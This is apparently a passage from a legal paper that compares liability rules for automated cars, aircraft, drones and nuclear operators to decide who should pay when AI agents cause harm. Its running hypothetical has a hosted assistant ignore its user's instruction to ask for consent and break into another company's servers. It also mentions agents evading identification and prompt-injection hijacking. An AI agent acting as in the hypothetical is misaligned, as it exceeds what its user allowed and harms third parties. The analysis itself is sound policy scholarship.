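The commission also considered what happens when a human takes over. A car whose system has broken down still counts as driving itself until a person deliberately takes over. If someone takes over to avoid a danger the system created, the comments suggest that the provider may remain the driver until the danger has passed. A law on agents would need a similar rule. Without one, a user who interrupted an agent halfway through a disastrous task would become responsible for the disaster.

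The act binds nobody until a state enacts it. Legislators in Washington State, for example, tried to enact it through the House bill *HB 2470*.

### The German keeper and the technical supervisor

Germany changed its liability rules least. In 2017 it amended the Road Traffic Act so that a person who activates an automated driving function and uses it to control the car is still the driver, even with their hands off the wheel. The test resembles California's, but it affects compensation because German law still presumes that the driver was at fault.

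A second amendment in 2021 allowed cars with no driver, within operating areas that a state authority has approved. The keeper remains strictly liable under section 7, as for any other car. The caps are double those for an ordinary accident, at ten million euros for deaths and injuries and two million for property damage. Parliament gave manufacturers new safety duties but did not make them strictly liable to victims.

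The law also created a technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve a manoeuvre when the car cannot continue by itself. The supervisor must respond when the car reports a problem but does not have to watch each journey. The keeper must make sure someone does this job and must buy insurance that also covers the supervisor. Since the supervisor is not a driver, the presumption of fault does not apply, and a victim who sued the supervisor personally would have to prove carelessness.

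This gives the victim the same defendant as before, with more money available to pay the claim. But the keeper of a driverless car has even less influence on how it drives than the keeper of an ordinary car, who can at least choose a careful driver when lending it out.

### Insurer first, blame later

Britain makes the insurer liable first. The rules are in Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, *Automated vehicles*, which the legal scholar Goudkamp calls by far the most significant British development on civil liability for automated vehicles. They cover only compensation and work in two steps.

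When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for the resulting deaths, injuries and property damage. The victim does not have to prove fault or a defect, and the car need only be a partial cause. The insurer must also compensate the car's own user, whose losses an ordinary liability policy would not cover if they had caused the accident themselves. For vehicles that need no insurance, such as those of some public bodies, the owner pays instead. Victims who were partly to blame receive less. The person in charge of the car receives nothing if the accident happened solely because they carelessly let the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

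The insurer can avoid paying in only a few cases. A policy may exclude harm to the insured person that results from software changes the policy prohibits, or from failing to install an update they should have known was critical for safety. The insurer must still pay a stranger hurt in the same accident, but it can then recover the money from the person who made the prohibited changes or failed to install the update.

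The second step is recourse. Once a judgment, an arbitration award or a binding settlement has fixed the sum, anyone else who was liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer to the same extent. The insurer can pursue the carmaker or the firm that wrote the driving software, but it must prove negligence or a defect, just as the victim would have had to. If it cannot, the insurer bears the loss and eventually passes it on to everyone who pays premiums. The Act therefore leaves the argument over responsibility to a company with engineers and lawyers instead of the injured person, who has already been paid.

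### The self-driving entity and the licensed operator

The 2018 Act has no role for an operator. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds two parties that come close to that role and keeps the insurer's duty to pay.

Before a car may drive itself, the government must authorise it, either individually or as a type. Each authorisation must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a firm with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally. The firm must be of good repute and good financial standing, and its name is on a public register. JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* predicts that it will be the carmaker or the software developer in most cases.

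The UK Act then distinguishes journeys with and without a *user-in-charge*, a person in the car who could take control but is not doing so. That person is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, but the immunity does not affect liability for damages. When there is no such person, as in an empty taxi, the government can require a *licensed no-user-in-charge operator*, who must detect problems during the journey and respond to them.

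If a car breaks traffic law, the government can order the self-driving entity to change its practices, unless a failure by the licensed operator was the sole cause. It can also issue a "redress notice", which may require the entity to compensate road users for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance. The government decides whether to issue a notice, and a victim cannot sue for one, though they can sue the insurer.

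Most of this has yet to be used in practice. The 2018 Act has been in force since April 2021, but the government had listed no vehicle under it by the time Parliament passed the 2024 Act. The official text of the 2024 Act still marks the part on self-driving entities and licensed operators as prospective, meaning not yet in force. The government cannot authorise any car until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and its consultation on a draft closed on 9 September 2026. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

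Permits for automated passenger services became available early, on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). By early September, no company in London had completed the first stage of the permit process, as Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. Uber and the British firm Wayve instead licensed their cars as ordinary private hire vehicles and began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September. A licensed driver sits behind the wheel and stays legally responsible while the software drives. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, found that no fully driverless passenger service had yet launched anywhere in Europe.

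### Engaging, owning and declaring an AI agent

A legislator could use any of the three American definitions in a strict liability rule for agents, although they were written for other purposes. The results would differ considerably.

| | A: Alice's hosted assistant | B: a company's customer-facing agent | C: a self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever engages it | Alice, or Y if she counts as a passenger | The customer, or the company if the customer counts as a passenger | The user |
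| Whoever owns the system | Y or the model developer | The software firm or the model developer | Probably the user, who owns the computer and a copy of the model |
| Whoever declares itself | Probably Y | Probably the software firm | Probably nobody |

Read literally, "whoever engages it" makes a shopper who asks a website for a refund strictly liable if the agent sends the money to the wrong person. Hardly anyone would defend that, so the rule needs something like California's definition of a passenger. Texas's definition of driving similarly covers steering, braking, changing lanes and responding to events, but not "determining destinations or waypoints". In the same way, Alice named a destination, a place in the class, and the agent chose the route, which went through Z's servers.

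The line between user and operator is harder to draw for agents than for cars. A robotaxi passenger cannot tell the car which lane to use, but a user can tell an agent which site to log in to and what to try if the login fails, and so partly controls how the agent does the task. A statute could make users operators only for the steps they dictated or approved. That would protect Alice, but it would bring back disputes about what exactly caused the harm. Automatic triggers also make the operator harder to identify. If an incoming email starts an agent, the person who "engaged" it is whoever set up the trigger, perhaps a year earlier and perhaps an employee who has since left.

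Ownership is a poor guide for software. It could mean owning the copyright, a copy of the program or the machine it runs on. Y owns its product but only buys access to the model inside it. The 2025 Texas rule names the owner of the vehicle, and the closest equivalent here is a server, which Y may well rent from a cloud company that knows nothing about Alice. The other possible operator under the Texas rule, the holder of the authorisation, fits software better. That would be Y in deployment A and either the company or the software firm in B, depending on which of them had to apply. In C nobody would hold an authorisation, since Texas requires one only for commercial transport.

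A declaration makes it easiest for a stranger to identify the operator, because a firm has put its name on a list. Declarations work only if something valuable depends on them, which for cars is access to the road. For agents it would have to be access to websites, payment networks or app stores, which would turn away agents that no firm had vouched for. OpenAI's signed requests are a start, but agents that pose as ordinary browsers still get in. A declaration is unlikely in C, because a developer who publishes a model's weights has no reason to vouch for what strangers do with them, and the user's agent runs without a declaration.

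Letting firms choose the operator also carries a risk. The uniform act has no express test of a provider's finances, and under its comments the provider may be an affiliate of the developer. This hardly matters when the only consequence is a speeding ticket. But if the provider had to pay for every harm an agent caused, a corporate group would have good reason to name a subsidiary with little money. A liability statute would need the British requirement of good financial standing, and probably compulsory insurance as well.

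Unlike the three American definitions, the German and British schemes provide for a person on duty when the user is not. Alice was asleep when her agent needed her consent. If Y had employed someone like the technical supervisor or the licensed operator, the agent could have asked that person instead. That would cost money, and an agent that ignored Alice's instruction to ask might also ignore Y's. But a firm that had to pay for the break-in could at least compare that cost with the damage.

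### One task and one number plate

These schemes all rely on properties of cars that agents mostly lack. A British authorisation must specify the feature that drives the car, how to switch it on and off, and the locations and circumstances in which it is safe. The car is held to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Somebody could write a similar authorisation for the agent in deployment B, perhaps covering refunds below a certain sum on the company's own orders. It is hard to see how anyone could write one for Alice's assistant, which may book a class today and sort out her tax return tomorrow. No single kind of competent human could serve as the standard for all its tasks, and a new version of the model could make last month's tests out of date.

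The 2018 Act and section 7 of the German Act also cover only death, injury and damage to property. Identity theft and Z's losses from the outage fall outside that, so the victims in Alice's case would probably get nothing under a copy of the British rule. A statute on agents would have to cover financial loss and leaked data. Insurers would then lose a limit that makes motor insurance affordable, because a car can damage only what is physically near it, while one agent can expose the records of everybody who uses a cloud service.

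Motor insurance also attaches to a vehicle that people can see and count, with its own registration number. An agent may run as thousands of copies at once, and a home user can start another without telling anybody. Insurers could cover the firm instead of the individual agent, much as a fleet policy covers all of a company's vans. That would suit Y and the software firm in B, and the insurer-first rule would spare victims from working out whether the fault lay in the model, the tools or the instructions. Covering firms would not reach Deployment C. Britain's motor insurers jointly fund a body that compensates the victims of uninsured drivers. An equivalent for self-hosted agents would need funding, most plausibly from the firms whose agents are insured.

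The rules for automated cars apply only when no human has to monitor the driving. The uniform act leaves out driver assistance, which is designed for a person who keeps watching the road, and Uber and Wayve's London service stays within the ordinary law by putting a driver in the seat. Y could try the same by requiring users, in its terms, to supervise the agent at all times. But Alice was in bed, whereas the London drivers are awake, trained and licensed. Britain has recognised the danger of firms advertising autonomy while leaving the responsibility with the user, and will restrict the marketing of automated vehicles from 7 January 2027 under regulations described in Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). A statute on agents would need a comparable rule to stop a firm that sells an agent to work unattended from relying on its own instruction to watch it.

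## The operator of an aircraft

An airliner may belong to a leasing company, fly for an airline and carry a crew that a third company employs. If a part falls through somebody's roof, the householder has no contract with any of these companies and may not know who they are. The Rome Convention, a 1952 treaty, was written for such cases. Its test for the operator is who controls the flight, whereas the test in the law on cars is who keeps the vehicle.

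### Use and control under the Rome Convention

The Convention covers damage on the ground from foreign aircraft. According to the English text in the University of Trento's *Convenzione sui danni causati da aeromobili stranieri a terzi sulla superficie* (1952), the victim has to prove only that an aircraft in flight, or something that fell from it, caused the damage. Article 2 makes the operator liable and defines the operator as the person who "was making use of the aircraft" when the damage happened. A company counts as making use of an aircraft when its staff fly it in the course of their work, even if they exceed their authority.

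As an exception to this definition, a person who grants the right to use the aircraft but keeps "control of the navigation" is the operator. Suppose a film company hires a plane and pilot from a charter firm for a day of aerial shots. The film company decides what to film, but the charter firm's pilot decides how to fly, so the charter firm is the operator. The exception still applies if the right of use passed through intermediaries, because it covers anyone from whom the user derived that right "directly or indirectly".

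Someone whose roof has been damaged cannot be expected to know about these contracts, so the Convention presumes that the registered owner is the operator. To avoid liability, the owner must prove that somebody else was the operator and, where the court's procedure allows, take steps to bring that person into the case. Ownership does not decide who finally pays, but it gives the victim someone to sue, and the owner, who knows where the aircraft went, has to identify the actual operator.

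Under Article 3, if the operator did not have "the exclusive right to use the aircraft" for more than fourteen days, whoever granted the right is jointly and severally liable with the operator. The test is the length of the right granted, not the time that has passed, so an airline with a two-month exclusive lease is solely liable from the first day, unless the lessor kept control of the navigation. Austrian courts take a similar approach to short car rentals, but they must weigh the features of each case, whereas a fixed number of days leaves little room for dispute.

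Under Article 4, if someone uses an aircraft without consent, the person entitled to control its navigation is liable together with the unlawful user, unless that person proves that they took due care to prevent the use. This is harsher than the German rule on stolen cars, under which the keeper stays liable only if the keeper's own fault made the theft possible.

The Convention caps compensation according to the weight of the aircraft. The limit is 500,000 francs for an aircraft of up to a tonne. For an aircraft above fifty tonnes, it is 10.5 million francs plus 100 francs for each kilogram above fifty tonnes. (The franc here is a fixed quantity of gold.) The cap does not apply if the victim proves that the operator meant to cause the damage. In return for strict liability, operators and owners cannot be sued under other rules for the same accident. Manufacturers do not have this protection,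 so a victim can still sue the maker of a faulty engine under ordinary law. An operator who has paid may also have a claim against the maker, since the Convention does not affect any right of recourse.

The *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties* (1952) had 51 parties in 2022, including Italy, Spain, Brazil and Russia, according to the status list kept by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. Britain and France signed in the 1950s but did not ratify, and neither the United States nor Germany is on the list. Canada, Australia and Nigeria joined and later withdrew. The Convention is a weak precedent if judged by how many large aviation countries accepted it, but its definition of the operator has lasted better than the treaty as a whole.

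### Britain makes the owner pay

Under Britain's *Civil Aviation Act 1982, Section 76* (1982), an aircraft's owner must pay, without proof of negligence, if the aircraft in flight or something falling from it injures someone or damages property on the ground. This does not apply if the victim's negligence contributed to the damage. Anyone else who is legally liable for the same damage, such as a careless maintenance firm, must indemnify the owner.

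Under section 76, liability passes from the owner to the hirer only if the owner has hired the aircraft out for more than fourteen days and does not employ any pilot, commander, navigator or other working member of the crew. The airline industry calls a lease with a crew a wet lease and one without a crew a dry lease. A wet lease never moves liability to the hirer, however long it lasts.

The British rule starts with the owner and the Rome Convention with the user, but they often identify the same person. The crew condition is a simpler version of the question of who controls the navigation, because a court can establish from a payroll who employs the pilot. The rules differ in practice on short dry leases, where the Convention lets the victim sue both the hirer and the owner. Section 76 itself provides a claim only against the owner, who may then recover from a hirer who was at fault.

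EU insurance law has its own definition of an operator. *Regulation (EC) No 785/2004 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004) requires airlines and other aircraft operators to carry insurance. In the version that the Dutch legal publisher Sdu (2019) reproduces, an operator that is not an airline is the person with "continual effective disposal" of the aircraft's use or operation. This test resembles the German keeper's power of disposal. The Regulation also presumes that the person in whose name the aircraft is registered is the operator, unless they can prove otherwise.

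### Lessors, financiers and hijackers

Companies that finance aircraft don't want to pay for crashes they could not have prevented, and US federal law protects them. Under section 44112 of title 49 of the US Code, set out in govinfo's *Limitation of liability* (2020), an owner, a lessor on a lease of at least thirty days, or a lender with a security interest is liable only if the aircraft was in its "actual possession or operational control". Congress added "operational" in 2018 and removed a phrase that some courts had used to limit the protection.

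*Court Invokes Federal Statute Protecting Aircraft Owners from Certain Liabilities* (Antonecchia, 2025) describes a case in which a federal court in New Mexico read operational control narrowly. In December 2022 an aircraft being delivered to a buyer in California stopped in New Mexico to refuel. It had no electric starter, so the people delivering it turned the propeller by hand, lost control of the aircraft and hit another one. The seller was still the registered owner and had approved the flight. American aviation rules define operational control as authority over "initiating, conducting, or terminating a flight", and the court held that approving the flight was not enough. Under the Rome Convention the owner would have had to prove that somebody else was the operator, which he could probably have done.

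Two treaties signed in Montreal in 2009 would modernise the Rome Convention. The General Risks Convention, reproduced in the University of Oslo's *Convention on Compensation for Damage Caused by Aircraft to Third Parties* (2009), covers ordinary accidents. It keeps the old definition of operator, including the exception for retained control of the navigation, but drops the presumption against the registered owner and the fourteen-day rule. Article 13 frees owners, lessors and financiers who are not operators from any liability to third parties, even under national law. Dropping the rules that help victims find a defendant may be acceptable for airliners, which carry an airline's name on the side, but it would be a poor model for software.

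The other Montreal treaty, the Unlawful Interference Convention, covers hijackings and sabotage (University of Oslo, *Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties*, 2009). The operator keeps that status when somebody else seizes the aircraft, and it pays victims up to a cap. Above that, an international fund financed by charges on passengers and cargo would pay up to three billion Special Drawing Rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or roughly four billion dollars. Victims can claim only from the operator, the fund and the people behind the attack. The operator may not recover from a manufacturer that proves it met the mandatory design requirements.

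Neither treaty is in force. ICAO's *Convention on Compensation for Damage Caused by Aircraft to Third Parties* (2009), a status list from December 2025, shows that twelve countries have ratified or joined the General Risks Convention, which needs thirty-five. Ten have ratified or joined the Unlawful Interference Convention, according to ICAO's *Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties* (2009). To take effect, that treaty also needs members that together account for 750 million departing passengers a year, and the nine members with published figures declared about thirteen million in total.

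The Montreal rule on hijacking could still settle whether a prompt injection relieves a careful keeper of liability. Under that rule, the firm running the agent would pay up to a cap, and a fund financed by a small charge on each subscription could cover the rest. The protection for manufacturers would be harder to apply to AI. Model developers could receive it only where the law sets binding design requirements for models, and those requirements would have to deserve the trust that aviation's have gained over decades.

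### Registering drone operators

Small drones are more like AI agents than airliners are, because they are cheap and private individuals fly them in large numbers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), which sets the EU's rules for drones, defines the operator almost circularly, as any person or company "operating or intending to operate" a drone. In practice, the register shows who the operator is.

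Operators must register if their drone weighs 250 grams or more, or could strike a person with more than 80 joules of energy. They must also register a lighter drone if it carries a sensor that can capture personal data, such as a camera, unless it is a toy. The recitals to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) cite security, privacy and environmental risks as reasons. In September, *Réglementation européenne* (Fred, 2026), an article on the French drone site Helicomicro, reported proposals for new requirements on drones above 100 grams.

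For most drones, the EU registers the operator rather than the drone. Each operator gets one registration number and puts it on all of its drones. Only drones that need certification, such as those that carry people, have to be registered individually. Many drones also broadcast their identity by radio in flight, so that people nearby can read it without physical access to the drone. The Regulation calls this direct remote identification.

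Further controls increase with the risk. A hobbyist flying a small drone within sight needs no permission. Riskier flights require an authorisation based on a risk assessment, or in some standard cases a declaration. The riskiest require certification of both the drone and its operator. People who build their own drones are exempt from most technical requirements but not from registration.

The Regulation leaves the question of who compensates a victim to other law, but it shows how a register can work when there are too many machines to track. A registration number for the operator could cover every copy of an agent. The exemption for home-built drones is a precedent for requiring the user in deployment C to register without requiring them to test the model.

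### Identifiers for AI agents

Researchers have proposed comparable systems for agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the aircraft as an example. An identifier can pick out one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about the type. The paper proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, which may be as small as a single chat session, and making information about it available to those who deal with it. A website could then check whether the system has a safety certificate, and an investigator would know whom to question after an incident. According to the paper, identifiers are most justified where a system can have large effects, for instance because it makes payments or contacts people.

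In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish identifying an agent from identity binding, which ties an agent or its actions to a legal person. The distinction matters for liability because an identifier that leads only to "session 48,213 of assistant X" gives the victim nobody to sue. They treat both as part of a wider set of shared systems outside the agents, including channels for reporting incidents and ways of undoing an agent's actions.

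South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how such a link could work technically. They extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. One credential identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has allowed the agent to do. A booking site could verify that a real customer had sent the agent and authorised it to spend, say, fifty euros.

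This is a good way to establish authority but a risky way to allocate liability. If the user is the only verified person in the chain, victims and courts will turn to the user. For Alice's assistant, a register built on user credentials would identify Alice as the operator, although a rule based on control might identify Y. Lawmakers would have to decide who the operator is before deciding whom to register.

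Privacy is a serious objection, and the Chinese proposal for accountable but anonymous agents mentioned earlier starts from it. A compromise could work like number plates, which show other road users a number but let only the authorities, or a victim with a good reason, learn the name. Agents would need more protection than cars, because sites could use a permanent number to combine their records of a person's medical appointments, job applications and political donations. The number would therefore have to differ from site to site. Whoever held the list connecting the numbers would still know a great deal about people's lives, and could exclude someone from online services by withdrawing their registration.

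Evasion may be the harder problem. People who intend harm won't register, and a person who controls the machine can remove an identifier or copy somebody else's. Drones have the same weakness, because a smuggler can leave the number off. Even a well-meaning user's agent may not identify itself when it causes harm. When Alice's agent broke into Z's servers, an identifier would have helped only if Y's systems had attached it to all outgoing traffic, whatever the agent did.

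A register can still be worthwhile if it makes the honest majority traceable and unmarked agents easy to spot. Like the declaration of an operator, it depends on websites and banks turning away unmarked agents, which they cannot do reliably while some agents pose as ordinary browsers.

### Does company Y control the navigation?

In deployment A, Alice was making use of the assistant when it broke into Z's servers. Under the Rome Convention, she would be the operator unless Y had kept control of the navigation. Y can update the agent, limit what it does and stop it at any time.

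None of these powers looks like navigation on its own. An aircraft manufacturer that orders a software update isn't flying the plane, and neither is a lessor whose contract forbids flights over war zones or allows it to demand the aircraft back. The New Mexico owner could presumably have refused to let his aircraft leave, but the court still found that he had no operational control. If the power to stop an agent were enough, the model developer would be an operator too, because it can cut off Y's access to the model. The words "directly or indirectly" would then cover the developer as well as Y, even though the developer knew nothing about the class Alice wanted to book.

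A better argument for Y's liability is that Y controlled the navigation during the task. Navigating means choosing the route, and Alice chose only the destination. Software on Y's servers selected each step, following Y's standing instructions and using the tools Y had given it. Y never handed this control to her, as an aircraft's owner does when the hirer's own pilot flies it. Y in effect supplied the aircraft with its crew, so the British rule would also make it liable, however long Alice's subscription ran. If Y did not control the route, no person did, and Alice would be liable as the user even though she was asleep and had told the agent to ask first.

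Y might reply that nobody controls an agent that ignores its instructions. The Convention deals with this objection through its rule on staff who exceed their authority, much as German law does for the employee who takes the van too far. But an AI agent is not an employee, so a statute would have to state an equivalent rule expressly. It could provide that a firm keeps control when it runs the agent and can see and interrupt the task while it is under way. Y would meet that test. A developer that only supplies the model would not, unless it also monitored and could halt individual tasks.

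A test based on retained control gives firms a reason to give up control. Y could move the agent onto Alice's own computer, remove the remote off switch and argue that she now controls it. That would make the agent more dangerous while reducing Y's exposure to claims. A legislator could prevent this by treating a firm as having any control it could reasonably have kept, but courts would then have to decide what was reasonable, which would move the rule back towards negligence. The Convention's fourteen-day rule avoids this problem because someone who lets another person use an aircraft for a short period is liable even without any control over it.

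The fourteen-day rule does not transfer well to AI agents. An airline that leases a plane for years usually takes over its crew and daily running, so duration is a fair sign of control. Alice takes over nothing by subscribing for a year. It is also unclear what she would have an exclusive right to. If "the aircraft" is her account, nobody else uses it and Y would escape liability under Article 3. If it is Y's whole system, thousands of customers use it at once and Y would be jointly liable for all of them. The British test avoids this problem because it is based on who supplies the crew.

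In deployment B, the operator under the aviation rules may be a different party from the keeper. The company uses the agent for its own business, so it is the operator unless the software firm controls the navigation. If the firm runs the agent on its own servers and the company has only filled in a template, the agent resembles an aircraft on a wet lease and the software firm should pay. If the company writes the detailed instructions, watches the agent and can overrule it mid-task, the software firm has kept much less control. Many arrangements will fall in between, and a customer whose refund went astray cannot see who controlled the agent. If the company named on the website were presumed to be the operator, the customer would not have to find out, and the company could then bring in the software firm, with which it has a contract.

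If two aircraft collide, Article 7 of the Convention treats each as having caused the damage and makes both operators liable to people on the ground. This rule would also offer a simple solution when two agents cause harm together, for example when a buying agent and a selling agent drive each other into a ruinous trade.

### A stranger harmed by deployment C

In C the user is almost certainly the operator, because only the user can steer or stop the agent and the developer retains no control. Article 3 could apply to the developer only on a strained reading, under which a free licence open to everyone is not an "exclusive right" to use the model. The natural counterpart of the aircraft is the individual copy, and the user has sole use of that copy indefinitely.

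A stranger who wants to sue has difficulty finding the user. A presumption that the registered owner is the operator would not help today, because no register of AI agents exists and the agent carries no mark. It would help a great deal if the law created a register and the user had signed up. The stranger could then take the agent's identifier from the server logs, obtain the user's name and sue. The user would have to prove that somebody else, perhaps a flatmate or an intruder, was running the agent, and would be better placed than the stranger to find out who was.

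The presumption would still not reach users who never registered, and they may well be the most likely to cause harm. A legislator could extend it to someone already on record, such as the holder of the payment account or internet connection through which the agent acted, since banks and internet providers know who their customers are. But a whole household, café or student residence may share a connection, and a holder without technical knowledge can find it nearly impossible to prove that somebody else's agent used it. A payment account is a safer basis because its holder has usually authorised the agent to use it, though it would not help with an intrusion that involved no payment.

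Even a correctly registered user may be unable to pay for the harm an agent causes. EU law requires drone operators who must be insured to give their policy number when they register, and a register of agents could include the same requirement. It is uncertain whether insurers would cover a home user's unrestricted agent at a price the user would pay. If they refused, the requirement would effectively ban self-hosted agents for people who obeyed it, while those who ignored it would carry on as before.

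## The licensed operator of a nuclear plant

Under nuclear law, a public authority names the operator of each plant before the plant starts up. That operator alone must compensate the public for a radiation accident, even if somebody else caused it. By contrast, a court works out who kept a car or controlled a flight after the accident, from the facts.

### Designation in advance

Two treaties set the pattern. The Paris Convention of 1960 has mostly Western European members, while the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to countries worldwide. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022), the text now in force, defines the operator of a nuclear installation as the person "designated or recognised by the competent public authority" as its operator. The Vienna text, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes,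 leaves the designation to the state responsible for the installation.

Neither definition mentions control, benefit or ownership. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the treaty's official commentary, the operator is normally whoever holds the licence. A state may choose somebody else, but courts must accept the state's choice, so a defendant cannot argue that another company really ran the plant.

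The victim must prove only that a nuclear incident at the plant, or involving material from it, caused the damage. Only war, hostilities, civil war and insurrection excuse the operator. Article 6 channels liability to the operator, meaning that it directs all claims to the operator and bars claims against others. A victim cannot sue the firm that designed the reactor or supplied a faulty valve, and the operator generally cannot recover from that firm after paying. The operator can recover from anyone who expressly accepted recourse in a contract, and from an individual who meant to cause the damage, but not from that individual's employer.

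The operator must carry insurance or other financial security, and the state must cover any shortfall. The original treaty set a low maximum on the operator's liability. The current one sets a minimum of 700 million euros per incident, or 70 million for less dangerous installations. Each country can decide whether to cap liability at or above the minimum, and Germany has no cap.

Under the treaty, an operator who sends nuclear material to another plant stays liable until the receiving operator takes charge of it or accepts liability in a written contract. Only an operator with a direct economic interest in the material may accept liability by contract, which prevents companies from shifting it to an operator in a country with low liability limits. If the material is stolen, lost or abandoned, the operator of the plant it last came from remains liable.

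### Why suppliers and insurers wanted channelling

Abraham's *Nuclear Liability* traces the idea to the United States. Until 1954 the federal government and the military ran all American nuclear facilities, and the government was liable for accidents. That year Congress let private companies own reactors. Under ordinary tort law, a victim could then have sued the supplier, the designer, the contractors or the manufacturer, and none of them could estimate what an accident would cost.

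Insurers could not estimate it either, because they had no accident statistics. From 1956 they formed national pools, in which many companies each took a share of the risk. Kyrtsis and Rentetzi (2021), in *From lobbyists to backstage diplomats*, use the insurers' archives to show how the pools helped shape the treaties. The pools wanted limits on what they might have to pay and a nuclear exclusion in ordinary policies. They also wanted liability concentrated on the operating company, since contractors free of liability after delivery would not need their own cover.

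Channelling liability to the operator avoids dividing limited insurance among many policies. In 1957 American insurers could offer about 60 million dollars of cover for one plant. If the operator and nine suppliers had each needed a policy against the same accident, insurers might have had to pay ten times for one event. To stay within their limit, they would have had to sell ten policies of six million each, leaving victims no better off and the operator with far less insurance. The commentary on the Paris Convention gives this as one of its two main reasons for channelling. The other is to spare everyone long lawsuits over who was legally responsible.

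Suppliers and governments also wanted to get the industry built, so the drafters did not ask whether the operator deserved to bear the whole loss. A supplier whose defective part causes a meltdown pays nothing. As a precedent for AI, channelling is better evidence of what makes a risk insurable than of what is fair.

William Belser, who chaired the European insurers' committee on atomic risks, warned that channelling could not be fully effective while neighbouring countries lacked the rule. A victim there could still sue the supplier.

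### Price-Anderson: open claims and one policy

Congress reached a similar result in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 without abolishing claims against suppliers. An American victim may still sue a reactor's designer or builder, but the operator's insurance pays the compensation, whoever is liable for the accident. Lawyers call this economic channelling, as opposed to the legal channelling of the treaties. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a single law firm represented the operator, the designer and the builder. Insurers paid about 71 million dollars in compensation and legal costs, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the American nuclear regulator (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021).

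At first the government promised 500 million dollars on top of the insurers' 60 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the public money with a fund that reactor operators pay into only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current system. Each site carries 500 million dollars of ordinary insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the operator of each large reactor in the country owes up to 158 million dollars per reactor, payable in annual instalments. With 95 reactors, the insurance and these payments provide about 15.5 billion dollars for one incident, or 16.3 billion with a surcharge. After a severe release, operators must also waive most of their legal defences, which brings their liability close to strict liability.

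The industry's liability ends at that sum, and Congress would decide whether to pay more. Critics call this a subsidy, because the companies do not bear the full cost of the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that Fukushima caused more than 90 billion dollars in damage, and Arceneaux and colleagues put the figure above 200 billion. The liability limit for an American accident involving three reactors at one site would be 47.8 billion.

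For victims of AI agents, the American method has an advantage over the European one, because a stranger who sues the wrong firm can still collect from the right insurer. Whether the people whose data leaked from Z sued company Y, the model's developer or the browser tool's supplier, the same policy would cover the claim. But the developer would have no more financial reason to take care than under the Paris Convention, because somebody else's insurer would pay.

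### India makes suppliers pay, then stops

India departed from the model in its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010, passed while the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster was still a political issue. Victims claimed compensation from the operator, as elsewhere, but section 17 gave the operator three grounds for recovering what it paid. Two matched the Paris exceptions for contracts and intended damage. The third allowed recourse when an act of the supplier or its employee, including supplying defective equipment or sub-standard services, had caused the incident. The Act also left room to sue operators in tort, outside its scheme.

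Foreign reactor makers largely stayed away. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* describes suppliers' exposure as open-ended and a key reason for their reluctance.

In December 2025 India's Parliament replaced the law with the SHANTI Act, which opens the industry to private companies. According to Mondaq, the Act defines the operator as the licence holder and removes defective equipment as a ground for recovering from a supplier. An operator can now recover from a supplier only under a contract or where someone intended the damage. The Wire reports that the Act also bars civil courts from deciding matters assigned to its claims bodies. The highest cap on an operator's liability doubled to 30 billion rupees (about 340 million dollars), but it applies only to the largest reactors, and the caps fall in steps to one billion rupees for the smallest. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025)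 notes that the government covers damage above the operator's cap, up to a total of 300 million Special Drawing Rights (roughly 400 million dollars).

*Back in Play*, from the American think tank CSIS, welcomes the change because American companies can now compete for Indian projects. Rathore's *Shared Liability* (2026) argues that the old clause was a critical incentive for safety, since suppliers knew they might have to pay. The South First notes that the governing party, the BJP, opposed weakening the clause in 2010, when it was in opposition. India's experience shows that supplier liability can keep suppliers out of a market. It provides little evidence about whether the clause made reactors safer, because the clause deterred many of the companies whose care it was meant to improve.

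### One designated operator for each agent service

A legislator could copy this method by requiring every agent service above some level of risk to have one designated operator. An authority would publish the operator's name, and the operator would have to insure the service and pay for any harm the service did. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian legal scholar, has made a related proposal for a single liable operator for AI.

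As with Britain's rule on automated cars, victims would have to show only that this agent caused the damage, not why. A British insurer may still raise that question with the carmaker afterwards. Under full channelling hardly anyone ever raises it, so the money that would have gone to lawyers and experts can go to victims or to lower premiums.

A statute that covered all copies of an agent with one insurance policy would have a precedent in the Paris Convention. The Convention lets a state treat several installations of one operator on the same site as a single installation, so that victims don't have to find out which one leaked.

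The rule on stolen nuclear material, like the Montreal treaty on hijacked aircraft, would keep Y liable if an attacker hijacked its assistant.

### What insurers offered and excluded

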